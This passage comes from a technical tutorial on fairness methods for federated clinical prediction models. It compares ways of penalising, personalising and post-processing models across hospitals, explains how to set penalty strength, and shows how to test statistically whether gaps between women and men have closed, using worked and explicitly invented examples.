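- On the five-site income data, it reduced the global gap from 0.160 to 0.107 in the FedFACT experiments.
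- In Wang and colleagues' tests on income data with very different sites, its accuracy averaged 67.9%, against 79.8% for FedAvg, and varied widely between runs.

A federation that already exchanges group statistics has little reason to prefer FairFed to the pooled penalty, which acts on the gap directly.

### Giving each hospital its own adjustment

Lei, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *pFedFair*, train a shared model for accuracy and give each site a copy that it adjusts for fairness. With $F_i$ as the ordinary loss at site $i$ and $F_i^{\text{fair}}$ as the loss plus a fairness penalty, they minimise

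$$\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\min_{w_i}\left\{F_i(w)+\lambda F_i^{\text{fair}}(w_i)+\frac{\lambda\gamma}{2}\lVert w_i-w\rVert^2\right\}$$

The last term ties each copy $w_i$ to the shared weights $w$. A large $\gamma$ keeps the copies close together, and a small one lets each copy fit its own hospital's patients.

Lei and colleagues argue that hospitals should not aim for a single model, even if features predict outcomes in the same way everywhere. Suppose 10% of women and 20% of men recover at each of two hospitals, and a model could predict perfectly who recovers. Demographic parity requires the model to predict recovery for the same share of women and men. At hospital A, where 90% of the patients are women, the most accurate share is 10%, which makes the model wrong for 1% of patients. At hospital B, where 90% are men, the most accurate share is 20%, again with 1% wrong. A model that uses the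 same share at both hospitals, anywhere between 10% and 20%, is wrong for 5% of patients on average.

That argument depends on demographic parity. Penalties that compare patients with the same outcome are zero for perfect predictions, so they create no such conflict in this example. For imperfect linear models, the differences between the vectors $v_k$ are the better argument for separate copies.

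In experiments on census, reoffending and face data, Lei and colleagues found that pFedFair combined accuracy and local fairness better than either a single fair model or full personalisation. They expect this advantage when sites have different mixes of groups but the same relationship between features and outcomes. Hospitals that give adrenaline to different kinds of patients don't share that relationship, so they may need local weights for accuracy as well as fairness.

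Makhija and colleagues' method, EquiFL, divides a neural network instead. Each site trains with a local fairness penalty and shares most of the network, but keeps its own last layer and its own constants in every layer. This is meant to stop one site's bias from spreading to another through the average. EquiFL makes no sense for logistic regression, because the model has only one layer and the hospitals would share nothing. In Duan and colleagues' tests, EquiFL cut the average local gap on the income data from 0.287 to 0.053, but accuracy fell from 84.5% to 77.0%.

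### Grouping similar hospitals

Clustering is a compromise between one model for everyone and one per hospital. Yang, Payani and Naghizadeh (2024), in *Friends in Unexpected Places*, start with several models. In each round, every site tests all of them on its own patients and picks the one with the lowest value of

$$c\cdot\text{loss}+(1-c)\cdot\text{gap}$$

The site trains that model further, and the server averages the results within each cluster. Sites choose purely by accuracy when $c=1$ and purely by fairness when $c=0$. Another version of the method first trains one shared model and lets each site adapt it. It then forms fixed clusters of sites whose adapted weights are similar and whose models are fair on each other's patients.

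Neither version adds a fairness penalty to training. Yet on simulated and census data, with $c=0$, Yang and colleagues found local demographic parity differences similar to or smaller than those of EquiFL and of correction after training. They also found that personalisation alone could make models fairer locally. One reason is that a model better suited to a site's own patients sometimes makes fewer errors for the group that the shared model served badly.

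With clustering, a hospital can only choose among the models the clusters have trained. If all of them disadvantage women at that hospital, nothing in the training loss closes the gap. Choosing by fairness alone can also select a useless model that makes the same prediction for everyone, because such a model has no gap. A federation of six hospitals can't form many clusters before each has too few patients with the rarer outcome. For such a federation, clusters are better suited to separating hospitals with clearly different treatment practices than to being the main fairness method.

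### Correcting the model after training

*A Post-Processing-Based Fair Federated Learning Framework* (Zhou and Goel, 2025) separates training from fairness correction. The hospitals train an ordinary model with FedAvg, and then each corrects its copy on its own data. No information about groups leaves the hospital, and training needs no extra messages. Each hospital can choose its own sensitive attribute, fairness measure and strength of correction, or skip the correction.

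They tested two forms of correction. One retrains only the last layer of a neural network, with a loss that combines prediction errors and the gaps between groups in true and false positive rates. The other, which Hardt and colleagues devised, randomly changes some of the model's yes-or-no predictions. A linear program chooses four probabilities, one for each combination of group and original prediction, to give the two groups equal error rates with the lowest expected loss.

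The model described earlier predicts good outcomes, which are rare, with a true positive rate of 60% for women and 70% for men, and false positive rates of 10% and 15%. If a missed recovery counts the same as a false positive, the way to equalise these rates with the fewest errors is to predict a poor outcome for everybody. This makes 160 errors among 1,000 patients, as many as the original model. If a missed recovery counts twice as much as a false positive, the best solution changes 12% of the men's positive predictions to negative and 3.5% of the women's negative predictions to positive. Both groups then have a false positive rate of 13% and a true positive rate of 61%, which is one point higher than before for women and nine points lower for men.

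A small hospital also has little data for estimating the correction. With 23 recovering women, a true positive rate of 60% has a standard error of 10 points, as large as the gap in this example. Zhou and Goel report consistent improvements with little loss of accuracy on four datasets, including electrocardiograms and chest X-rays. But the federated part of their method does not reduce sampling error in the correction, because each hospital estimates its own.

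The methods also differ in what they require when the model is in use.

| Method | Gap it targets | Same model at every hospital | Needs the patient's group to predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled penalty | Global | Yes | No |
| FairFed | Global | Yes | No |
| pFedFair | Local | No | No |
| Clustering | Local | Within a cluster | No |
| Retraining the last layer | Local | No | No |
| Changing predictions at random | Local | No | Yes |
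| Duan and colleagues' linear program | Either or both | No | Yes |
| *FedFACT*, during training | Either or both | No | No |
| *FedFACT*, after training | Either or both | No | Yes |

### Which gap to control

The main argument for local fairness is that a hospital treats only its own patients. Makhija and colleagues stress that each hospital uses its own copy of the model on its own population. If the model's score helps decide who gets an intensive care bed, women compete for beds with men at the same hospital, so a woman who scores too low at hospital A gains nothing from another woman's high score at hospital B.

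A regulator or health system can notice a gap between groups across all patients that no single hospital can see. In the two-hospital example, both hospitals could pass an audit while women across the system score far below men with the same outcome. This matters most when the score affects decisions between hospitals, such as who gets a transfer or where rehabilitation money goes. But a regulator can't rely on the global gap alone because, as Yang and colleagues point out, a model can satisfy a fairness requirement across a state and still be unfair at individual hospitals with different populations.

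Another reason for global fairness, according to Makhija and colleagues, is that it indicates how the model will perform at a new hospital. This is true only if the new hospital's patients resemble the whole pool. If the gap is −0.11 at one hospital and +0.11 at another, the pooled gap of zero is a poor forecast for a third hospital that resembles either of them. The spread of the local gaps is more informative.

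The law may settle this choice in some places. Duan and colleagues write that a hospital network is legally required to be fair to everyone it serves, but they cite H.R. 7585, the Health Equity and Accountability Act of 2022, which is a bill and not an enacted law.

Before trying to remove a gap between hospitals, it helps to check whether the scores are wrong. Patients at hospital B may score higher because ambulances reach them sooner and more of them recover. If the model is calibrated at both hospitals, forcing the pooled average scores for women and men closer together would make its predictions less accurate. The health system would instead have to fix the inequality in the ambulance service. If the model underestimates recovery at hospital A, correcting the model's constant term for that hospital both improves the predictions and narrows the gap.

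When the gap between hospitals reflects real differences in prognosis, a federation can penalise only the first sum in the formula for the pooled gap:

$$\left(\sum_k p_k\,(m_{1k}-m_{2k})\right)^2$$

The hospitals can compute this penalty separately for each outcome, from the same cell totals as the pooled penalty. Each outcome's penalty removes one direction from a linear model, however many hospitals take part, and ignores differences in score between hospitals. Gaps that favour different groups at different hospitals still cancel out, so each hospital has to check its own gap afterwards. A hospital whose gap is clearly larger than its sampling error can then adjust its copy of the model.

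## Setting the strength of the penalty

Once a federation has decided which gap to penalise, it still has to choose the penalty's strength, λ. Wu and colleagues' results with FedIDA changed as they varied λ. The number has no meaning on its own, because the same λ can be a weak penalty on one dataset and an overwhelming one on another.

### The accuracy-fairness curve

Practitioners usually start by training the model at many values of λ and plotting each model's prediction error against its remaining penalty. With the ridge term held fixed, λ is the rate at which training loss rises as the penalty falls along this curve. At λ = 2, cutting the penalty by a further 0.001 raises the training loss by about 0.002. At λ = 0 the rate is zero, so the first small reduction in the penalty adds almost nothing to the training loss on any dataset.

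Berk and colleagues compare datasets by their price of fairness. If $w^*$ is the model trained without a penalty, the price of keeping at most a share $\alpha$ of its penalty is

$$\text{PoF}(\alpha)=\frac{\min_w \ell(w)\ \text{ subject to }\ f(w)\le\alpha f(w^*)}{\ell(w^*)}$$

A price of 1.05 at $\alpha=0.1$ means that removing 90% of the penalty raises the error by 5%.

In an invented example, a model has a log loss of 0.250, and women who recover score 0.60 below men who recover. The penalty is the square of that gap, and closing the whole gap would raise the log loss by 0.012. Near its minimum, the loss grows roughly with the square of the distance the weights move, so closing half the gap would raise the log loss by only about 0.003, a quarter as much.

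| Share of penalty left (α) | Score gap | Log loss | Price of fairness | λ required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.250 | 1.000 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.253 | 1.012 | 0.033 |
| 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.257 | 1.027 | 0.10 |
| 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.260 | 1.039 | 0.30 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.262 | 1.048 | No finite value |

Under this approximation, the λ that halves the gap equals the increase in loss from closing the gap completely, divided by the square of the gap, which here is 0.012/0.36 = 0.033. If closing the same gap raised the loss ten times as much, halving the gap would require a λ ten times as large. The λ that worked in one study is therefore a poor guide to choosing λ in another.

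On real data, the curves of accuracy against fairness vary a great deal. With the individual penalty, Berk and colleagues found that accuracy fell roughly in proportion to the reduction in the penalty on four of their six datasets. On the other two, which covered reoffending and credit default, the penalty could be reduced to a certain level with almost no loss of accuracy, but accuracy fell steeply beyond that. Reducing the individual penalty lowered accuracy more than reducing the group penalty on most of the datasets, but not on those two.

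A constant exchange rate makes λ hard to tune. If the curve is nearly straight, a λ slightly below its slope leaves the model almost unchanged, while one slightly above it moves the model almost to the other end of the curve.

### How FairFML chooses λ and the ridge term

In Li and colleagues' method, each site first trains a model without a penalty and records its accuracy. The site then raises λ in fixed steps until accuracy drops below 99.5% of that value. The federation combines the sites' stopping points into a common range and picks equally spaced values of λ from it.

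For each λ, they then tune γ, the strength of the ridge term, in two passes. They first try ten values between 0.0001 and 0.1, and the user picks the best one based on both prediction and fairness. They then try ten values in a narrower range around it, for a total of 20 federated training runs per λ. Two of the eight final values of γ lie at the edge of the narrower range, so a slightly wider range might have included better ones.

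The paper's main text ends the common range at the largest stopping point among the sites, but a caption in its supplement uses the smallest. Suppose three hospitals stop at λ = 5, 10 and 30. Using the smallest value protects the most sensitive hospital, but the other two get a weaker penalty than they would have accepted. Using the largest allows a λ six times the level at which the most sensitive hospital had already lost too much accuracy. If the federation judges candidates by their average results, it may miss that hospital's loss. It is safer to search up to the largest value but reject any candidate that exceeds the accuracy-loss limit at any hospital.

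The supplement also gives a step size of 5, yet the final models used λ between 1 and 3. Those values could have come from a finer grid within the range, but Li and colleagues do not explain how they chose among them.

The stopping points are also noisy. The smallest simulated site had only 322 test patients. If the site measures accuracy on those patients, two extra wrong predictions are enough to stop the search. Taking the smallest or largest of six such results tends to pick the site most affected by chance.

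### Why accuracy is a weak stopping signal

In the cardiac arrest cohort, 89.3% of patients had a poor outcome, so a model that predicts a poor outcome for everyone is 89.3% accurate. If the model without a penalty is 89.7% accurate, this useless model is within the permitted 0.5% drop in accuracy, and the limit may never stop the search.

Accuracy also stays the same when a predicted probability changes without crossing the threshold. For example, each patient in a group might have a 40% chance of recovery. If the penalty lowers their predicted probability from 0.4 to 0.2, the model still predicts a poor outcome for all of them and is still right 60% of the time, but their average log loss rises from 0.67 to 0.78.

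Log loss is a better stopping signal because the true probabilities give the lowest expected loss. Squared error, which Berk and colleagues used for their curves, has the same property. A useful baseline is the log loss of 0.340 from giving every patient the average probability of 10.7%. If the model without a penalty reaches 0.250, its features reduce the loss by 0.090. A penalty that raises the loss to 0.259 removes a tenth of that reduction.

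AUROC and calibration help show how the penalty has worsened predictions. If log loss rises but AUROC holds steady, the model still ranks patients well, and refitting a slope and constant may correct its probabilities. If AUROC falls, the model has lost information about who will recover, and this refitting cannot restore it. Hospitals should check calibration separately for women and men, since errors in opposite directions can cancel in the overall average.

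Log loss is a sum over patients, so hospitals can pool it like any other total. AUROC depends on comparisons between patients, including patients at different hospitals. To pool it, hospitals can count the patients with each outcome in narrow score bands, or settle for averaging their own AUROCs.

### Separating the penalty from shrinkage

The ridge term pulls weights towards zero, which narrows score gaps even without a fairness penalty. When the outcome is rare, it can also narrow gaps in decisions. Suppose the average score is −2.5 and, among patients who recover, women average 0 and men 0.5, both with a standard deviation of 1.5. At a threshold probability of 0.5, the model identifies 50% of these women and 63% of these men. Halving every weight, while adjusting the constant to keep the average score at −2.5, reduces these shares to 5% and 9%. The gap falls from 13 points to 4, although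 the model ranks patients as before.

The FairFML experiments used values of γ between 0.0038 and 0.0223, which are large enough to shrink a model's weights substantially. For example, a model could have a single feature, whether the patient had a treatable rhythm, as 31.6% of the cohort did. If 23% of those patients recover and 5% of the others do, the feature's weight is 1.74 without a ridge term. When the loss is an average over patients, γ = 0.01 cuts the weight to 0.92, and γ = 0.02 cuts it to 0.63. Training for only ten rounds may not reach these values. Li and colleagues report γ only for the FairFML models, so some of the improvement over plain FedAvg could be due to shrinkage.

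Shrinkage can itself enforce fairness, and one method in Scutari's *fairml* package uses ridge regression for this purpose. A federation that wants to know what its fairness penalty contributes therefore has to compare equally shrunken models. The simplest way is to choose γ by log loss at λ = 0 and keep it fixed as λ rises. If γ has to change, each penalised model needs a comparison model with the same γ and λ = 0. Dividing the score gap by the standard deviation of scores within a cell also helps, because shrinking all the weights by the same factor does not change that ratio.

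### Fixing the gap and letting the algorithm find the weight

A federation can instead state the largest gap it will accept and have the algorithm adjust the penalty weight during training. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, recommend this for any non-negotiable requirement. In one experiment, they required a classifier to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. None of the 20 fixed weights they tried, spanning six orders of magnitude, gave an average of 70%. The 14 smallest left it at 54% or less, and the other six raised it to 75% or more. When they let the weight adapt, 15 of 20 step sizes reached the target, with an accuracy of 84%. The fixed weight that came closest to the target had an accuracy of 74%. They acknowledge that a finer search might have found a suitable fixed weight.

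Their case is weaker for the squared group penalty in logistic regression. That problem is convex, so for any permitted gap above zero, some λ gives the same model as a limit set at that gap. *Lagrange multipliers in Maximum likelihood estimations and Least squares problems with Constraints* (2026) adds that a squared penalty can work well at moderate strength when the true multiplier is small, which here means that closing the last of the gap raises the training loss only slightly. A stated limit still has the advantage that outsiders can check it. As Ramirez and colleagues point out, loosening a limit is more visible than lowering a penalty weight, which can pass for routine tuning.

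FedFair, from Chu and colleagues, keeps the average of the sites' gaps in loss, $G$, within a permitted gap $\tau$. Because $G$ can be positive or negative, the server keeps two multipliers, $\lambda_a$ and $\lambda_b$.

1. The server sends the model weights and both multipliers to the sites.
2. Each site returns its gap, the gradient of that gap and the gradient of its ordinary loss.
3. The server takes a step that lowers the average loss plus $(\lambda_a-\lambda_b)G$.
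4. It updates the multipliers with a step size $\eta$:

$$\lambda_a\leftarrow\max\{\lambda_a+\eta(G-\tau),\,0\},\qquad \lambda_b\leftarrow\max\{\lambda_b+\eta(-G-\tau),\,0\}$$

Chu and colleagues also shrink the multipliers very slightly at each step to speed up convergence. With $\tau=0.05$, their step size of 0.05 and a gap of 0.15, $\lambda_a$ grows by 0.005 per step. If the gap falls to 0.04, $\lambda_a$ shrinks by 0.0005 per step. $\lambda_a$ settles when the gap is about 0.05, or returns to zero if the model meets the limit without the penalty. Hospitals that share cell totals can use the pooled score gap $D$ instead of $G$.

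Every step requires an exchange, and Chu and colleagues lowered the step size for the model weights only once every 20,000 steps, whereas FairFML's training took ten rounds. Updating the multipliers once per FedAvg round would be more practical for hospitals.

A model that meets the limit in training may exceed it on new patients. On a dataset with 1,600 training records, FedFair's neural network had a wider gap on test data once the limit fell below about 0.075. On income data, tightening the limit below 0.10 narrowed the gap in loss but widened the gap in true positive rates. The limits in *FedFACT* did not hold exactly on new data either. A federation should therefore set the training limit below the gap it can accept.

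Hu, Wu and Smith (2022), in *Fair Federated Learning via Bounded Group Loss*, limit each group's average loss instead of the difference between groups. The server runs several rounds of FedAvg with fixed multipliers and then updates a number $\theta_g$ for each group $g$, adding a step size times the amount by which the group's loss exceeds the limit. The multipliers follow from

$$\lambda_g=B\,\frac{e^{\theta_g}}{1+\sum_h e^{\theta_h}}$$

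so their total never exceeds $B$. With two groups, $B=5$ and both $\theta_g$ at zero, each multiplier is 1.67. Suppose the limit is 0.27, women's loss is 0.30 and men's is 0.24. With a step size of 10, $\theta$ becomes 0.3 for women and −0.3 for men, and the multipliers become 2.18 and 1.20. If the final model still exceeds the limit by more than a set tolerance, the algorithm returns no model at all.

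This keeps the problem convex and gives no reason to make predictions worse for the better-served group. But using the same limit for both groups is misleading when their outcome rates differ. If 8% of women and 12.5% of men recover, predicting the group's average probability for everyone gives a log loss of 0.28 for women and 0.38 for men. To meet a limit of 0.30, a model would have to improve on the group average for men but not for women. Hu and colleagues also offer a version with separate limits for each outcome, which suits a rare outcome better.

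### One λ for all hospitals or one for each

With the pooled penalty, separate strengths have no separate effect. If hospital $k$ uses its own $\lambda_k$, FedAvg minimises

$$\sum_k\frac{n_k}{n}\lambda_k(v\cdot w)^2$$

which is the pooled penalty multiplied by the average $\lambda_k$, weighted by hospital size. A hospital that chooses zero only weakens the penalty for everyone.

With local penalties, each hospital's λ affects how much its gap counts. Suppose a hospital with 3,000 patients uses λ = 1 and one with 1,000 uses λ = 5. After weighting by patient count, their penalties have coefficients of 0.75 and 1.25 in the total, so the smaller hospital has more influence on the shared model, even though its gap is harder to measure. Setting a separate limit on each hospital's gap is also difficult. Chu and colleagues found that requiring a small gap at every site soon became impossible, and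 Hu and colleagues got a better balance of accuracy and fairness from limits over all patients than from limits at each site.

A separate λ makes more sense when each hospital keeps its own copy of the model, because the choice then mainly affects that hospital's patients. Even so, a small hospital should start from the common value and change it only if its data clearly support doing so.

### A worked choice

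Before training, the hospitals set aside 20% of their patients for a final test. They choose λ by five-fold cross-validation on the other 80%, scoring each patient once with a model trained without that patient. Li and colleagues describe only a training set and a test set. If the test patients also guide the choice of λ and γ, the final results will look better than they should.

The hospitals also write down their rule in advance:

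- Among patients who recover, the score gap between women and men must be at most 0.20.
- Log loss must not rise by more than 0.010 at any hospital.
- The average prediction must be within 2 percentage points of the outcome rate for both women and men.
- If several candidates qualify, the hospitals take the smallest λ.

They fix γ at the value that gives the lowest log loss when λ = 0 and get these results, which are invented. For comparison, the last row is for a model with no penalty and a larger γ.

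| λ | Accuracy (%) | Log loss | AUROC | Score gap | Largest rise in log loss at a hospital | Largest calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.2 | 0.250 | 0.875 | 0.62 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 0.01 | 90.2 | 0.251 | 0.875 | 0.47 | 0.001 | 0.4 |
| 0.03 | 90.1 | 0.253 | 0.872 | 0.33 | 0.004 | 0.7 |
| 0.1 | 90.0 | 0.257 | 0.866 | 0.17 | 0.009 | 1.2 |
| 0.3 | 89.9 | 0.260 | 0.861 | 0.09 | 0.016 | 1.8 |
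| 1 | 89.9 | 0.261 | 0.859 | 0.07 | 0.019 | 2.2 |
| 0, larger γ | 90.0 | 0.257 | 0.874 | 0.44 | 0.008 | 0.5 |

The rule selects λ = 0.1. Smaller values leave too wide a gap, and larger ones worsen the model too much for at least one hospital. Accuracy would not have helped choose λ, because even at λ = 1 it is within 0.5% of its starting value. Shrinkage alone cannot explain the result. At the same log loss, the larger ridge term in the last row leaves a gap of 0.44, compared with 0.17 for the penalty.

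In a cohort the size of Li and colleagues', the standard error of this gap would be about 0.12, so a value of 0.17 does not show that the true gap is below 0.20. If the hospitals had set the limit at 0.10, no candidate would have passed, because λ = 0.3 and λ = 1 both raise log loss too much at one hospital. The hospitals would then have to report that no model met the rule, and either look for better features or openly agree on a different limit before anyone opens the test data.

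## Testing whether the gap has closed

The hospitals have chosen λ = 0.1, and nobody has yet looked at the patients they set aside. The score gap of 0.17 from the search does not settle the matter. They chose this model partly because its gap was small, so some of that may be luck, and a small gap in average scores can still leave a gap in decisions. The final test has five steps:

1. Every hospital runs the penalised model, and an unpenalised one for comparison, on its own held-out patients at a threshold fixed in advance.
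2. The hospitals calculate the gaps in true positive rate, false positive rate and positive predictions, both at each hospital and over all patients.
3. They report each of these rates for women and for men, next to the gap.
4. They check calibration separately for women and men.
5. They retrain the model without one hospital, test it there, and repeat this for every hospital.

Pooling the rates takes little communication, because each hospital only has to send the number of positive predictions along with its cell counts. The difficulty is that few test patients have the rarer outcome.

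### How far chance moves the gap at one hospital

Take a hospital with 1,484 patients, a typical size for the simulated sites in the cardiac arrest cohort. Li and colleagues held out 30% of patients for testing, which here means 445 people, about 46 of them with a good outcome. If women and men recover at equal rates, those 46 are roughly 28 men and 18 women. With $m_1$ and $m_2$ recovering patients in the two groups and true positive rates $r_1$ and $r_2$, the standard error of the gap is

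$$\sqrt{\frac{r_1(1-r_1)}{m_1}+\frac{r_2(1-r_2)}{m_2}}$$

If both rates are 0.8, this is 0.12, and a 95% interval extends about 0.24 either side of the measured gap. A measured gap of 0.10 in favour of men is therefore compatible with a true gap of 0.34 in favour of men or 0.14 in favour of women. One woman more or less moves the women's rate by 5.6 points. (The formula is itself only approximate with 18 patients.)

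The gap in positive predictions is calculated from all 445 patients, about 174 women and 271 men. If the model predicts a good outcome for 20% of each group, the standard error is 0.04. That is three times as precise, but this gap doesn't show whether the model misses a larger share of the women who will recover than of the men.

Even with the whole cohort of 7,425 patients pooled, the test set has only about 238 patients with good outcomes, and the standard error of the gap in true positive rates is still 0.05. *Translation of Black-Box Clinical Prediction Models into Standalone Transparent Nomograms* (2026), a study of deaths after heart transplantation, treats a racial category with 54 deaths as too small to support any separate finding. The hospital above has fewer good outcomes than that, with 46 across both groups.

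### Comparing two models on the same patients

The rates for women and men come from different patients, so their sampling errors are independent and their variances add. The heart transplant study uses the same reasoning to compare AUROCs between groups. The errors are not independent when comparing the penalised model with the unpenalised one, because both models score the same patients. If the women in the test set happen to be easy cases, both models will do well on them.

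Treating the two models' gaps as independent would give the change in the gap a standard error of 0.17 at this hospital. But suppose the models disagree about only 10% of the recovering patients, with about as many gains as losses. Everyone else contributes nothing to the change, and its standard error is 0.10. A paired bootstrap takes this overlap into account:

1. Each hospital draws a random sample of its test patients with replacement, as large as the original test set.
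2. It applies both models to that same sample and sends the cell counts for each.
3. The server calculates both pooled gaps and subtracts one from the other.
4. They repeat this 2,000 times. The middle 95% of the differences is the interval for the change.

The gaps in step 3 have to keep their signs. An absolute gap is almost never exactly zero, so its bootstrap interval would nearly always exclude zero, even for a fair model.

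This interval covers random variation in which patients at these hospitals were chosen for testing. It doesn't cover random variation in training, so the hospitals should also retrain both models a few times on different splits of the data. The interval doesn't cover differences between these hospitals and others either.

### Why the largest gap is biased upward

The equalized odds difference drops the signs of two gaps and takes the larger. Both steps turn chance differences into apparent unfairness. If the true gaps are zero and the measured ones have standard errors $\sigma_T$ and $\sigma_F$, its expected value is approximately

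$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}\left(\sigma_T^2+\sigma_F^2\right)}$$

With a false positive rate of 15%, $\sigma_F$ is 0.04 at this hospital, and the formula gives an average equalized odds difference of 0.10 even for a perfectly fair model. Averaging over six such hospitals still gives about 0.10, because every value is positive. Li and colleagues' main results are averages over sites of measures built this way.

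The bias also depends on the model. A model that finds only 10% of recovering patients and has a false positive rate of 1% would have an expected difference of 0.07, although it is no fairer and much less useful.

More groups make the problem worse. If the 46 recovering patients were spread evenly over four racial groups with identical true rates of 0.8, the highest measured rate would exceed the lowest by about 0.24 on average. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026), which evaluates fairness constraints on eight datasets, notes that its difference measures set no minimum group size. A follow-up check in the paper kept only groups with at least 30 test records, which removed 8 of 1,235 people from the reoffending data and 30 of 20,000 from the census data. In the remaining groups, the demographic parity constraint narrowed the gap for all six models.

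A hospital can estimate the bias by shuffling the labels "woman" and "man" among test patients with the same outcome and recalculating the measure. The average over 1,000 shuffles is roughly what the measure would be if gender made no difference. If the shuffled average is 0.10, a result of 0.11 is no evidence of a gap.

### How many patients a real test needs

Suppose the hospitals want an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.05 in true positive rates at the usual 5% significance level. If women make up a share $a$ of the recovering patients and the rates are around 0.8, the number of recovering patients they need is

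$$N=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\times 0.8\times 0.2}{0.05^2}\left(\frac1a+\frac1{1-a}\right)$$

For $a$ = 0.39, as at the hospital above, this is about 2,100 patients with good outcomes. At the cohort's outcome rate of 10.7%, the test set would need about 20,000 patients. If 30% of patients are held out for testing, the whole dataset would need about 66,000, nearly nine times the size of the cohort. The registry data run from April 2011 to June 2015 and include 793 patients with good outcomes who met the study's criteria. At that rate, collecting 2,100 would take about 11 years, even if all of them were used for testing.

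A test on the pooled set of 238 recovering patients has an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.15. For the same chance at the single hospital, the gap would have to be 0.34.

To show that the gap has closed, the hospitals need to name the largest gap they would tolerate and show that the whole confidence interval for the gap falls within that limit in either direction. Failing to find a gap is not enough. Even if the true gap were zero, they would need about 2,300 recovering patients to have an 80% chance of showing that it is smaller than 0.05, using the 90% interval conventional for such tests. Most federations will have to accept a wider margin or say openly that they can't tell from their data whether the gap has closed.

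### Who gained and who lost

A gap in true positive rate can close in several ways. Here are three invented replacements for the model introduced at the start, each with no such gap.

| | Women found, of 40 | Men found, of 120 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 24 (60%) | 84 (70%) | 0.10 |
| Model A | 28 (70%) | 84 (70%) | 0 |
| Model B | 24 (60%) | 72 (60%) | 0 |
| Model C | 20 (50%) | 60 (50%) | 0 |

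Model A identifies four more of the women who recover. Model B identifies no more of these women and misses 12 more of the men who recover. Model C does worse for both groups. The true positive gap alone can't distinguish the three models, so the hospitals have to report each group's true positive rate. Even model A may wrongly predict recovery for more women, because a model can identify more of the women who recover by predicting recovery for more women in general. The false positive rates would show whether this happened.

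Published papers often give only the difference and the ratio. For demographic parity with two groups, those are enough to recover both rates:

$$\text{higher rate}=\frac{\text{difference}}{1-\text{ratio}},\qquad \text{lower rate}=\text{ratio}\times\text{higher rate}$$

Suppose a penalty lowers the rate at which a model predicts a good outcome from 25% to 16% in one group and from 15% to 12% in the other. The difference between the groups falls from 0.10 to 0.04 and the ratio rises from 0.60 to 0.75, so both measures improve even though both rates fall. Whether the lower rates are bad depends on how many of the lost predictions were right.

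Rounding makes this calculation imprecise. If the difference is reported as 0.04 and the ratio as 0.75, the higher rate could be anywhere between 14% and 18%, and the uncertainty grows as the ratio approaches 1. The identity also doesn't show which group has the higher rate. It is only approximate for averages over sites, and it can fail for equalized odds because the difference and the ratio may come from different rates. For example, the original model has an equalized odds difference of 0.10 and a ratio of 0.67, which would give a higher rate of 30%, but none of its four rates is 30%.

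A ratio can be misleading by itself. On the loan data in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, a constraint brought one model's ratio between income groups from 2.78 to 0.97, but did so by predicting default for about 40% of borrowers in every income quartile. The choice of measure matters as much. With logistic regression on an American survey of medical spending, a demographic parity constraint cut the demographic parity difference by 81%, but an equalized odds constraint cut the equalized odds difference by only 12%.

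Al Noman, Hashem and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Demographic Balance*, found similar disagreement among models that predict deaths in intensive care, where their assessment of a fairness method depended on whether they used AUROC, sensitivity or false positive rate. They also found that results for one attribute at a time could hide very different error rates in subgroups that combine attributes, even fairly large ones. Hospitals should check these subgroups where they have enough patients, but the hospital with 18 recovering women has too few to divide them by race as well.

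All of these rates depend on the recorded outcome being the right one. *KAISEN* (2026), a paper on a tool for auditing clinical risk models, gives the example of a widely used algorithm that predicted health costs as a stand-in for health needs. The algorithm gave Black patients lower scores than equally ill white patients, and its overall performance figures did not show this disparity.

### Calibration within each group

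A penalty that raises women's scores and lowers men's may leave women's predictions too high and men's too low. The simplest check is to compare each group's average prediction with its outcome rate. At the single hospital, the standard error of this comparison for women is about 2 percentage points, as large as the limit in the hospitals' rule. Across all the cohort's test patients, it is about 1 point.

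A more thorough check compares how often women and men with the same score recover. The heart transplant study adds a term for group to a model that predicts the outcome from the score, then tests whether the fit improves by more than chance. Of the existing risk models in the study, the test flagged only IMPACT, which was also the only one that used sex and race as inputs.

*An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) explains that if the same score means a different true risk for women and men, decisions based on it are less justified for one group. The paper's summary measure averages the difference in outcomes over all scores, so errors in opposite directions at low and high scores can cancel. A plot of predicted against observed risk for each group shows both errors.

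Hospitals generally can't have both calibration and equal error rates, so they also have to decide how much calibration matters. Neher and Wolfson (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance*, make calibration their main criterion but say the choice depends on the clinical use. *KAISEN* reports calibration, demographic parity and equalized odds side by side, and the hospital decides which violations it can't accept.

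### What penalties have done to clinical models

Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah (2020) provide the broadest early evidence in *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction*. They trained neural networks on three databases with about 199,000, 8.1 million and 26,000 patients to predict deaths, long stays and readmissions. For each of 25 combinations of database, outcome and sensitive attribute, they tried six penalties at ten strengths each. Three penalties compared average predictions, much like the group and outcome-separated penalties, and three compared whole distributions.

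Without a penalty, the models were well calibrated in every group but ranked patients much better in some groups than in others. Penalties that compared patients with the same outcome usually narrowed the gap they targeted. With few exceptions, they also made predictions worse for every group, and more so as the penalty got stronger. Calibration within groups generally worsened too.

Penalties for demographic parity had more varied effects. One of them raised the AUROC for Black patients from 0.66 to 0.69 in predicting readmission within 30 days. With one penalty based on true positives, the gap between the sexes that it was meant to reduce rose from 0.0056 to 0.0069 at the highest strength.

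These results are a warning for anyone who uses an outcome-separated penalty, but the amount of damage may differ in other settings. Pfohl and colleagues' largest penalty strengths were far higher than a limit on log loss would allow, and their networks used up to 540,000 features. Pfohl and colleagues also suggest that constraints might have done less damage than penalties.

Ignoring the ridge term, the unpenalised model has the lowest possible average loss on the training data. No other weights can lower the training loss for both women and men, so the penalty has to raise it for at least one group. The hospitals can still check whether the group that the model served badly has gained.

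Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) later found a different pattern in medical images. For *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild*, they trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston, some with methods that reweight groups or remove information about them. The rate at which the ordinary models missed enlarged hearts differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 or over. Several of the methods closed this gap with a similar AUROC, both overall and for the worst-served group.

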